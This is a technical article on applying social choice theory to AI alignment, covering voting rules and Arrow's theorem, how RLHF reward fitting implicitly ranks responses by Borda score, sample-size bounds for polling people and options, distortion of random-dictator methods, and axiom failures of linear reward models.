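# Social choice methods for aligning and evaluating AI when people and options are too many to ask about

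## Voting theory, human feedback and the problem of too many people and options

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It goes back to eighteenth-century arguments about elections and took its modern mathematical form in the 1950s. More recently, researchers have begun applying it to artificial intelligence, because companies tune language models (the programs behind chatbots) on the judgments of many people who disagree. Some procedure for combining those judgments then determines what the model does, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

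### Majorities, points and cycles

A voter is whoever ranks the options, and an alternative is anything the voters could choose, such as a candidate, a policy or a chatbot's reply. A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst, and all the voters' rankings together form a preference profile. Rankings leave out strength of feeling. A voter's utility for an alternative is a number that records how much it is worth to that voter.

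Suppose five voters face three alternatives. Three rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. One way to choose a winner is to compare the alternatives two at a time by majority vote. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 votes to 0. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet thought such an alternative should win. A also wins under plurality, which counts only first places, and under Copeland's rule, which counts the majority comparisons each alternative wins. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none.

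Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, proposed a rule based on points. With three alternatives, the Borda rule gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. A collects 6 points, B collects 7 and C collects 2, so B wins. A loses to B because two of the five voters rank A last and give it no points, while nobody ranks B last. The same totals come from adding up the votes in the pairwise contests: B gets 2 of the 5 votes against A and all 5 against C, which is 7 out of 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), defines the Borda score in this second way, as the share of comparisons an alternative wins against a randomly drawn alternative. B scores 0.7 and A scores 0.6. This version is useful for AI because it requires only a way of drawing alternatives, not a complete list of them.

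The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that whether A or B should win is still disputed. Changing the points given for each place does not settle it in Condorcet's favour either. Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, gives a profile of seven voters: three rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, one ranks B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B. A beats each rival 4 to 3. A and B have three first places each, but B has more second places, so B scores higher than A under any points system in which a second place is worth more than a last.

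A worse problem with majority comparison is that it may not produce a winner. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The Schulze rule is one way to rank alternatives when majority preferences form a cycle. It treats each majority win as a link from the winner to the loser, as strong as the number of voters behind it. A chain's strength is that of its weakest link, and X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) notes that the rule always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists and that it is independent of clones, so adding a duplicate of one alternative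 cannot change whether some other alternative wins.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters in which any of three alternatives can win, depending on the voting rule, which the voters do not choose. Four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. The majorities form a cycle, with A beating B by 12 to 11, B beating C by 13 to 10, and C beating A by 15 to 8. Borda elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the next choice, elects A. Schulze's method elects B, because the chain from B through C to A has strength 13 and the direct link from A to B has only 12. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

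### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this problem is general. With three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of his conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out. The method must work for any rankings the voters might hold. It must always return a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle. If everyone prefers A to B, the result must put A above B. No voter may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows. And the collective order of A and B must depend only on how the voters rank A against B, wherever they place C.

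Practical rules usually violate the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the five-voter example, if the two voters who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C, nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now has 8 Borda points to B's 7 and the winner changes. Majority comparison satisfies independence but can produce cycles. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that avoiding dictators and vetoes requires weakening independence. That is tolerable in an election, because the list of candidates is public and fairly stable, but more awkward when the alternatives are whatever texts a language model happened to produce.

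Arrow also excluded utilities from his framework because he thought the strengths of different people's preferences could not be meaningfully compared. Suppose each of the five voters in the earlier example values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. If the three voters who prefer A value B at 0.9, B has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.6. If they value B at only 0.1, A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.46. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot determine which option has the higher average utility.

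### How human feedback trains a model

A language model trained only on internet text can produce repetitive or harmful responses. Nobody can fully specify good behaviour, but people are much better at recognising a good answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on their judgements. It starts by sampling two or more responses to the same prompt, usually from the model itself. A paid annotator picks the best one, and many annotators do this for many prompts.

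The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, to these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response x to response y depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice the reward model is a neural network, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

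The formula has no term for who the annotator is. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer x and this pair is the only data, x's fitted score is about 0.4 higher than the other response's. The gap is the same whether two groups firmly disagree or everyone slightly favours x and sometimes makes mistakes. Standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise around one shared standard. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitting step ranks responses by their Borda scores, so it acts as a voting rule even where its designers thought of it as statistics.

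Last comes the optimisation. The trainer adjusts the language model to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, normally the version from before this stage:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_base is the reference model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has drifted from π_base. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies each response's probability under π_base by a factor proportional to e raised to the power βr(y). If two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward half a point higher, the tuned model produces that response about 1.6 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can in this way turn a small error in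 aggregation into a large change in behaviour.

One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. In another, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a second model judges responses against them. The disagreement then shifts to whose principles go on the list. Conitzer and colleagues quote the researchers who introduced the method as saying they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

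### Where elections stop fitting

An election ballot lists every candidate, but nobody could list or rank every reply an AI might give. A reply of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms, most of them gibberish. Even 100 candidate replies to one prompt make 4,950 pairs, and an annotator may see only one of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person gives one answer and the answers split evenly, the population might be indifferent or divided into two opposed halves, and single comparisons cannot distinguish these cases.

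Arrow's framework fixes the people and the alternatives in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is already an awkward fit for real elections, which reuse one method on new candidates and new voters every few years. Language models are trained for use on new cases, and Halpern and colleagues list three ways in which the results have to generalize: from the responses people judged to unseen responses, from the chosen prompts to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. They also note that, unlike in voting theory, the reward model is only a means of tuning another model. A reward model can satisfy every property one might ask of a voting rule and still lead to a tuned model that does not.

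An and Du (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical formulations of social choice fit poorly with the scale and changing conditions of present systems. Random sampling helps with scale, because for some goals the number of people and texts that must be sampled does not grow with the size of either population.

RLHF is also only one of several places where the problem turns up, and the voters are not always people.

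| Problem | Who votes | On what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reward | Annotators | Sampled responses to a prompt | A score for every possible response |
| Writing principles for a model | Members of the public or other stakeholders | Candidate principles | A constitution |
| Choosing a group statement | Members of the group | Statements that a person or a model could write | One statement |
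| Choosing a slate of statements | A population with differing views | The same kind of statements | A small set that represents the population |
| Ranking models | Tests or tasks | AI models | An order from best to worst |

In the last row, models are ranked by their results on each test, and a voting rule combines the rankings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats AI systems as candidates in this kind of vote and includes Schulze among its rules. The list of candidates is short and known, but it is less clear which tests should count as voters. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a similar system in which each ethical principle is used to rank a model's possible outputs, and a further rule combines those rankings.

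### The agenda of 2024 and the field in 2026

The paper by Conitzer and eleven colleagues came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and appeared at a machine learning conference the next year. They wrote that little work had yet connected computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI systems. They argued that drawing on computational social choice would make these systems fairer, catch more factual mistakes and win broader acceptance, and they set out questions for others to work on.

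One question was what the alternatives are. The paper ruled out the model's internal parameters, which no voter could make sense of, leaving a few sampled responses, all possible responses, probability distributions over responses, or small sets of answers that a model could present together. Another question was who gives the feedback. Developers had mostly recruited people through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk. The paper instead suggested the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or elected or delegated representatives. Other questions were what form the feedback should take, which ideas from voting theory matter most in this setting, what to do when people's answers do not reflect settled preferences, and whether a divided population should share one AI system or have several.

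The paper is more concrete about how to combine the feedback. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule could merge the rankings before developers fit a reward model. Or developers could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, run it for a simulated cross-section of the population, and aggregate the predictions. The most radical version skips fine-tuning and holds a simulated vote every time a user asks something. Simulation makes up for the shortage of human answers, but the results are only as fair as the model's predictions about people who were never asked.

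The paper also gave an example of how the aggregation rule affects whether evaluators report honestly. Two evaluators rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the average, the third can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third gains nothing by exaggerating. The paper offered arguments and designs but no experiments.

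Two years later, Halpern and colleagues surveyed the results. They sort them by what social choice has contributed: identifying the voting rules implicit in methods such as RLHF and DPO, proving that those methods violate requirements a voting rule should meet, and proposing alternative rules. They call this work social choice for AI and distinguish it from AI for social choice, in which language models help a group deliberate or draft a common position. Progress on the agenda's questions has been uneven. The survey's mathematics is mostly about how to combine feedback and how much a few comparisons can reveal. Its theorems rely on modelling each annotator as a random draw from the target population, and whether real annotators resemble such a draw is an empirical question.

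## Why a random sample of people and options can be enough

Suppose for now that it does hold, and that every annotator is drawn at random from the population whose views matter. A standard result about averages then gives the number of people to ask, which does not depend on the size of the population.

### From one question to a thousand

Take one yes-or-no question, such as whether people prefer response x to response y. Some share of the population prefers x. A pollster wants to estimate that share to within ε, and accepts a chance δ of missing by more. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that a random sample of k people misses by ε or more at no more than 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for k gives

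$$k = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = δ = 0.05, the required sample is 738 people, whether they are drawn from a town of 50,000 or a country of 300 million. Population size doesn't matter because each random draw finds a supporter with a probability equal to the share of supporters. Increasing precision takes many more people than increasing confidence. Halving the margin of error ε to 0.025 quadruples the sample to 2,952, while cutting the chance δ of missing that margin from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 only about doubles it, to 1,521.

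Suppose a pollster puts 1,000 questions to the same 738 people. Each estimate has up to a 5 per cent chance of missing, so as many as 50 could be expected to miss. The usual remedy is to use the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the pollster allows each question a chance of 0.05/1,000, which raises the required sample to about 2,120 people. A million questions would require only about 3,500, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. The union bound holds however the answers are related, so the same people can answer every question. The same arithmetic applies when the voters are tests drawn at random from a large collection.

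Many voting rules can be computed from little more than such shares. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, worked out how many randomly sampled complete ballots are needed to find the winner with error probability at most δ, if at least a share ε of all votes would have to change to alter the result. Plurality needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² ballots, regardless of the number of candidates. Borda with m candidates needs on the order of ln(m/δ)/ε². Their bound for instant runoff grows with the cube of m, which makes sense because a small error in an early round can change who survives into the next.

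### Drawing the options

Options can be sampled too, because anyone with access to a language model can draw replies from it. Suppose a share p of its replies are good, by whatever standard. The chance that m independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm), and this falls to δ at

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

For p = δ = 0.05 about 60 draws will do. The person drawing needs no idea of what a good reply looks like.

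Identifying the good reply among the 60 is a separate task that requires more sampling. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* for statements that no group has cause to veto. About 1/ε draws will contain such a statement, but identifying one takes on the order of 1/ε².

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 1,000 statements each have the support of exactly half the population, and 100 random people judge them all. If opinions on the different statements are unrelated, most statements will score close to 50 per cent in the sample, but the top scorer will typically have about 66 per cent. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of support for a statement named in advance, but it tends to overestimate support for the winner. This is called overfitting in machine learning, and it happens because picking the highest score favours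 statements that are more popular in the sample than in the population.

We can avoid this problem by making all the estimates accurate at once, so that the winner's estimate is accurate whichever statement wins. The union bound shows that a sample of 2,120 people is enough to do this for 1,000 statements. It gives no finite sample size for an infinite set of statements, because the number of people it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of statements. It also overstates how many people are needed when statements have almost the same supporters, because it counts their errors separately even though those errors are almost the same.

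The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the number of options with a measure of how varied their patterns of support can be. It is the size of the largest group of people for which every pattern of support is possible. For example, if people stand along a line and each statement wins over exactly those within some interval, there are infinitely many possible intervals, but the VC dimension is 2. With two people, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. With three, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one. The sample needed to make all the estimates accurate to within ε at once grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε².

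*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies this to statements written by a language model. If people and statements are points in a three-dimensional space of opinion, and people like the statements nearest to them, the VC dimension is 4. Even without this geometry, the VC dimension of a finite set of options is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. For all 100-word texts from a vocabulary of a million words, that is below 2,000. Fish and colleagues use the dimension, d, to bound how many people's views a model must read at a time when it helps to write k statements that together represent a population. A random group of order k⁴(d + ln(k/δ)) is enough, however large the population. Because of the k⁴ factor, which is already 625 when k = 5, the group must be large for all but the shortest lists.

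Fish and colleagues also describe how sampling can fail without some limit on variety. If every small group of people has a statement that only its members like, a model that reads the views of one such group may return that statement and overlook one with wide support. The researchers think real opinions have too much structure for this to happen, which is plausible, but it is an assumption about people that can't be proved mathematically.

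The VC dimension can be finite even when there are infinitely many options. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) considers lotteries over m alternatives, where each person either accepts or rejects each lottery. There are infinitely many lotteries, but the VC dimension is at most m, so the rejection rates in a large enough random sample of people are close to those in the population for all lotteries at once.

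### Qiu's representative social choice

People will not answer 1,000 questions, let alone one about every prompt a chatbot might receive. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) therefore uses a collection of person–issue pairs as its data. Each pair comes from drawing an issue and a person at random and recording how that person ranks the issue's possible outcomes. A dataset of human feedback has roughly this form if a prompt with two responses counts as an issue. New issues then include the unseen prompts and unseen responses to which Halpern and colleagues want feedback to generalize.

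Some issues can be more likely to come up than others. Qiu calls these probabilities the saliency distribution and also uses them to weight the issues when judging the result. The result is a complete set of answers, including answers to issues that nobody in the sample considered. It has to come from a candidate space, which is the set of available combinations of answers. For a legislature these combinations might be sets of compatible laws, and for a language model they are the behaviours that training can produce.

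When every issue has two outcomes, a candidate's score is the probability that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Majority vote, in this framework, picks the candidate that agrees with the most sampled pairs. The VC dimension now concerns issues instead of people: it is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates offer every combination of answers. Ten issues that can each go either way, independently of the others, give a dimension of 10. Three parties with fixed platforms give at most 1, however many issues the platforms cover. With a sample S of size

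$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}\left(\ln \mathrm{VC} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

for some constant c, every candidate's score in the sample lies within ε of its score in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that the majority winner is within 2ε of the best candidate. At worst the sample flatters the winner by ε and undersells the best candidate by ε, and the winner still had to come out at least level.

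Qiu leaves c unspecified and does not estimate the VC dimension of any language model, so a developer cannot use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons to collect. For a network with billions of parameters, the bound would probably be far too pessimistic anyway, because such networks often generalize from much less data than VC theory requires. The score is also an average, so deciding an issue that makes up one draw in 1,000 against the wishes of the entire population can lower the score by only 0.001, far less than the 2ε that the theorem allows.

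Issues with three or more outcomes need a different method, because it is no longer clear which candidate a sampled ranking supports. Qiu uses scoring mechanisms, which give each candidate points for how well its ranking matches each sampled ranking and select the candidate with the highest average. The selected candidate's score is also within 2ε of the best possible. If there are I issues with N outcomes each, a sample of order (IN ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough. This bound grows linearly with the number of issues because it assumes nothing about how they are related.

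Three or more outcomes also bring back Arrow's theorem. Qiu restates its conditions for a method that sees only a sample, and asks that the chance of breaking them shrink exponentially as the sample grows:

- **Pareto efficiency.** If two candidates differ only in how they order two outcomes of one issue, and everyone in the population agrees on that order, the method does not choose the candidate that has it the wrong way round.
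- **Independence.** The collective order of two outcomes depends only on how the population ranks those two.
- **Convergence.** Unless the population splits exactly evenly between two outcomes, the method settles on one order for them.

No separate ban on dictators is necessary. The pairs are anonymous, so the method treats blocs of equal size alike. If one bloc with less than half the population could dictate, so could another of the same size, and the two cannot both dictate.

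Qiu's weak impossibility theorem shows that no sample-based method can meet all three conditions for every population when issues have at least three outcomes and the candidate space contains every possible combination of rankings. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, with identical preferences within each bloc. No two outcomes can tie, so convergence forces the method towards a single definite result as the sample grows, and Arrow's original theorem then applies. Collecting more data therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's result, which holds even when the whole population's preferences are known.

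The strong theorem covers restricted candidate spaces. An order of two outcomes is privileged if any candidate with the opposite order can switch to it, changing nothing else, and stay in the space. Each privileged order "u above v" is represented by an arrow from u to v. If the arrows for any issue form a loop through three or more outcomes, no sample-based method can meet the three conditions, even though independence and convergence are now required only for pairs of outcomes with arrows in both directions.

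Qiu illustrates the arrows with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants. Two are charged with burglary, one over $5,000 and the other over $50,000, and the jury considers it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly. For the defendant in the smaller burglary, a switch towards leniency is always allowed but a switch towards severity may not be, so the arrows all point one way and cannot form a loop. A third defendant is charged with an unrelated fraud, for whom the jury may rank the sentences in any order. Arrows therefore run both ways between every pair and form a loop, so the impossibility applies.

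Qiu proves only a weaker form of the converse. For any pattern of arrows without such loops, Qiu constructs at least one candidate space that has those arrows, and possibly more, in which some method meets all three conditions. It is not known whether every loop-free space allows such a method.

### Decisions from one voter, or three

The work described so far aims to learn the population's preferences fairly well. Some earlier voting results need almost no knowledge of those preferences, because they guarantee only that people's average dissatisfaction stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum. They place voters and alternatives in a common space and measure a voter's dissatisfaction with an alternative by the distance between them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the expected average dissatisfaction with its choice and the lowest average dissatisfaction any alternative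 would give.

Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, start from the simplest such method, which asks one random voter for a favourite and adopts it. Its distortion is at most 3. Let a be the best alternative for the population, u the voter drawn and f the favourite of u. Since u is at least as close to f as to a, the distance from a to f is at most twice the distance from u to a. Any other voter v can reach f by way of a, so

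$$d(v,f) \le d(v,a) + 2\,d(u,a)$$

Averaging over all v and u gives three times the best average cost, using a single question. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule with distortion at most 2.1248, and no rule can get below 2.11264, even with everyone's complete ranking. The draw must be random, because a method that always consults the same few voters ignores everyone else, and its distortion grows with the population.

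Letting a random dictator decide is risky. Suppose 999 of 1,000 voters stand at A and one stands at B, a distance of 1 from A. The lone voter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding, and would choose B, where the voters' total distance from the chosen option is 999 times what it would be at A. The expected total distance is only about twice the minimum, but the expected square of the ratio between the total distance and the minimum is about 1,000, and it grows with the population.

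Fain and colleagues' remedy is to draw three voters at random, with replacement. Two name their favourites and the third, the referee, chooses between them. In the example, B now wins only if the lone voter is drawn at least twice, a chance of about 3 in a million, and the expected squared ratio falls to about 4. They prove that it never exceeds 21, for any number of voters and alternatives, which also caps the distortion at √21, or about 4.58. This proven bound on the average is somewhat worse than the single dictator's 3, but the risk is far lower. The referee's comparison is necessary, because no method that asks voters only for a fixed number of top choices can keep the squared ratio bounded, even if it asks everybody.

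Each additional sampled voter further reduces the risk of a poor result. In *Concentration of Distortion* (2020), Fain, Fan and Munagala have k random voters nominate their favourites, and the whole population then chooses among the nominees by Copeland's rule. In a large population, the chance that the winner's total distance from the voters is more than c times the minimum is at most (11/c)^k, for any c above 11. With ten nominators, the chance of exceeding 22 times the minimum is below 1 in 1,000. A factor of 22 is a very loose standard, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of voters or alternatives.

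Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) show in *Can a Few Decide for Many?* that a large enough random panel gets close to the best alternative, assuming it chooses whatever is best for its own members. With m alternatives, a panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² people brings the population's expected average distance from the chosen alternative within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. They also show why the panel's size must depend on m. In their example, every possible panel has its own alternative, at distance 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else, and one more alternative is just over 3 from everybody. A small panel overfits by picking the alternative made for it, which leaves the population's average distance at almost three times the minimum.

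Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, replace the number of alternatives with a dimension, much as VC theory does. There are infinitely many ways to divide a budget among m projects, but if people's costs change smoothly with the amounts, a panel of size on the order of m ln(1/ε)/ε² comes within ε of the lowest expected cost. The guarantees in both studies apply to a typical draw. An unlucky draw can produce the worst possible panel, and Caragiannis and colleagues show that the cost of its decision may then exceed that of the best decision by a factor that grows with the population. They can rule this out with a selection method that uses everyone's position in the space, but sampling was meant to avoid collecting that information.

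### What a sample cannot supply

If one vote decides an election, a sample will almost certainly miss that vote, which is why Bhattacharyya and Dey had to assume a margin of victory. A pollster also can't use a small sample to check the margin very precisely beforehand. According to *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015), no sample whose size is independent of the electorate can estimate the margin with an error that shrinks to a negligible share of all votes as the electorate grows.

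Asking each person only one question also leaves some facts about a population hidden, such as whether an even split comes from indifference or from two opposed groups. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study this in a model where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the researcher can choose comparisons freely. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary around that average. Two per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of views. Datasets for training language models usually do not record which annotator gave which answer, so researchers cannot link two answers from the same person.

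A random sample can also miss rare replies and small groups. If a model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 times, 60 draws have only a 6 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 3,000 draws. A group that makes up one person in 1,000 has nearly an even chance of being absent from a random sample of 738 people. The guarantee also does not cover a reply that the model never produces, even if everyone would have preferred it.

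The same goes for people the recruiters cannot reach. Suppose four-fifths of a population use a survey platform, and a policy has the support of 60 per cent of those users and 10 per cent of everyone else. True support is 50 per cent. A sample from the platform will settle on 60 per cent, and recruiting another 100,000 users will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

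## One reward for everyone, and the voting axioms it breaks

Even with a perfect sample of people and responses, a developer has to turn conflicting comparisons into scores. The standard practice is to pool all the comparisons, ignore who made them, and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model.

Annotators often disagree because some of them have made a mistake, for instance when one of two proofs contains a hidden error. Treating disagreement as noise makes sense in such cases. If each of 25 annotators independently picks the better proof 70 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong on only about 2 per cent of pairs. Halpern and colleagues grant that the method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. A reward model also covers responses that nobody has judged, which an ordinary voting rule does not.

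Because of the fit's link to Borda scores, the method leans towards answers that most people find acceptable when their values differ. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the tuned model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the sampled responses follow the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. The classic complaint is that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

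### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt, and suppose we know the share P(y ≻ z) of the population that prefers y to z, for every pair of responses. Comparison responses come from some distribution D, and the reward model is free to give each response any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means minimising

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

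where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The score r(y) appears both in the comparisons that y wins and in those it loses. Adding up the two contributions gives the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

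The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is the fitted model's probability that y beats a random response. This probability is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. The derivation above doesn't, so it applies to people who disagree.

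Of the five voters in the opening section, three ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A. With A's reward fixed at 0 and all three responses equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model gives A a 42 per cent chance of beating B, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer A. It also makes A's lead over C too large and B's lead over C too small, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three shares. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same rankings in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colours as the alternatives, and find it counterintuitive that training would favour red when three people in five like blue best.

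The answer also depends on D. If A and B are equally common but C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A gets the higher Borda score, though nobody's preferences have changed. This dependence causes the problem with near-identical responses, which has its own section below.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair but record only which response the majority preferred. The proof still works if P(y ≻ z) is set to 1 when most annotators prefer y and 0 when most prefer z. The left side of the equation then becomes the share of majority contests that y wins, so the fit ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which puts A first in the example. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this Copeland RLHF and prove that, with unrestricted rewards and everyone's complete rankings, it always ranks a Condorcet winner first and never reverses a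 unanimous preference.

The drawback is that a 51–49 split counts for as much as unanimity. Finding out which response the majority prefers also takes many people. If 60 per cent of the population prefer one response, there is only a 68 per cent chance that most of a random panel of five will agree, and raising that to 98 per cent requires about 100 people.

### When the reward has to be linear

So far we have assumed that each response can have any score. A real reward model computes its scores from a limited number of parameters, which creates problems that Borda and Copeland don't have in an ordinary election.

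In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response is a list of d numbers, its feature vector. Each person has a list of d weights, and values a response by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The method must output one list of weights, which determines the reward used for everyone. This simplified model resembles practice. A typical reward model turns text into a vector, called an embedding, and applies a final layer of weights to it. If the developer freezes the embedding and trains only the last layer, the reward is exactly linear.

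A linear reward rules out most rankings. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four orders, so a linear reward can't put the middle response first, even if a voting rule would. When the number of features d is fixed, the number of rankings of m responses that a linear reward can produce grows only like a power of m, while there are m! rankings in total.

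Ge and colleagues test methods against two axioms. Pareto optimality, which comes from Arrow, requires the result to rank one option above another if everyone prefers the first. When the majority preferences contain no cycle, they form a ranking, and pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return that ranking if some list of weights can produce it.

Their main theorem is that fitting a linear reward by minimising a convex loss can violate both axioms. A loss is a penalty for scoring a pair in the wrong order, and it is convex if its slope never falls as the error grows. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, and so are most of the alternatives engineers use, because convex functions are easy to minimise.

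The proof starts from three responses with two features each, X = (2, 1), Y = (1, 1) and Z = (0, 0). Suppose two-thirds of people rank them X, Y, Z and the rest rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 2 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores in each pair should differ by about 0.69. They can't, because the gap between X and Z has to equal the other two gaps combined. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The first feature is also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so it gets a weight of 0.47 and the second feature gets zero.

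Each response now gets a close copy that is lower by a small amount h on the first feature. The copy of Z is also higher by h/2 on the second. The majority's weights are (1, 4) and the minority's are (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Copy of X | (2 − h, 1) | 6 − h | −2 + h | 0.94 − 0.47h |
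| Y | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Copy of Y | (1 − h, 1) | 5 − h | −1 + h | 0.47 − 0.47h |
| Copy of Z | (−h, h/2) | h | h | −0.47h |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the copy of Z to Z, but the fitted reward ranks Z higher. When h is small, the copies barely affect the fit, since they repeat the original comparisons four times and add three tiny ones. Everyone agrees on only one comparison, and it is one of the tiny ones, so getting it wrong barely worsens the fit. The method also breaks majority consistency, since the weights (1, 4) would produce the majority's ranking.

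The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), under which they would prefer Z to its copy. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the theorem still holds once it is corrected. The weights (1, 4) work, for example.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the reward function's weights. When people disagree about a pair of responses, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss because it strongly contradicts some of them. This keeps the weights small, so comparisons compete for influence over them. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the data, have the most influence.

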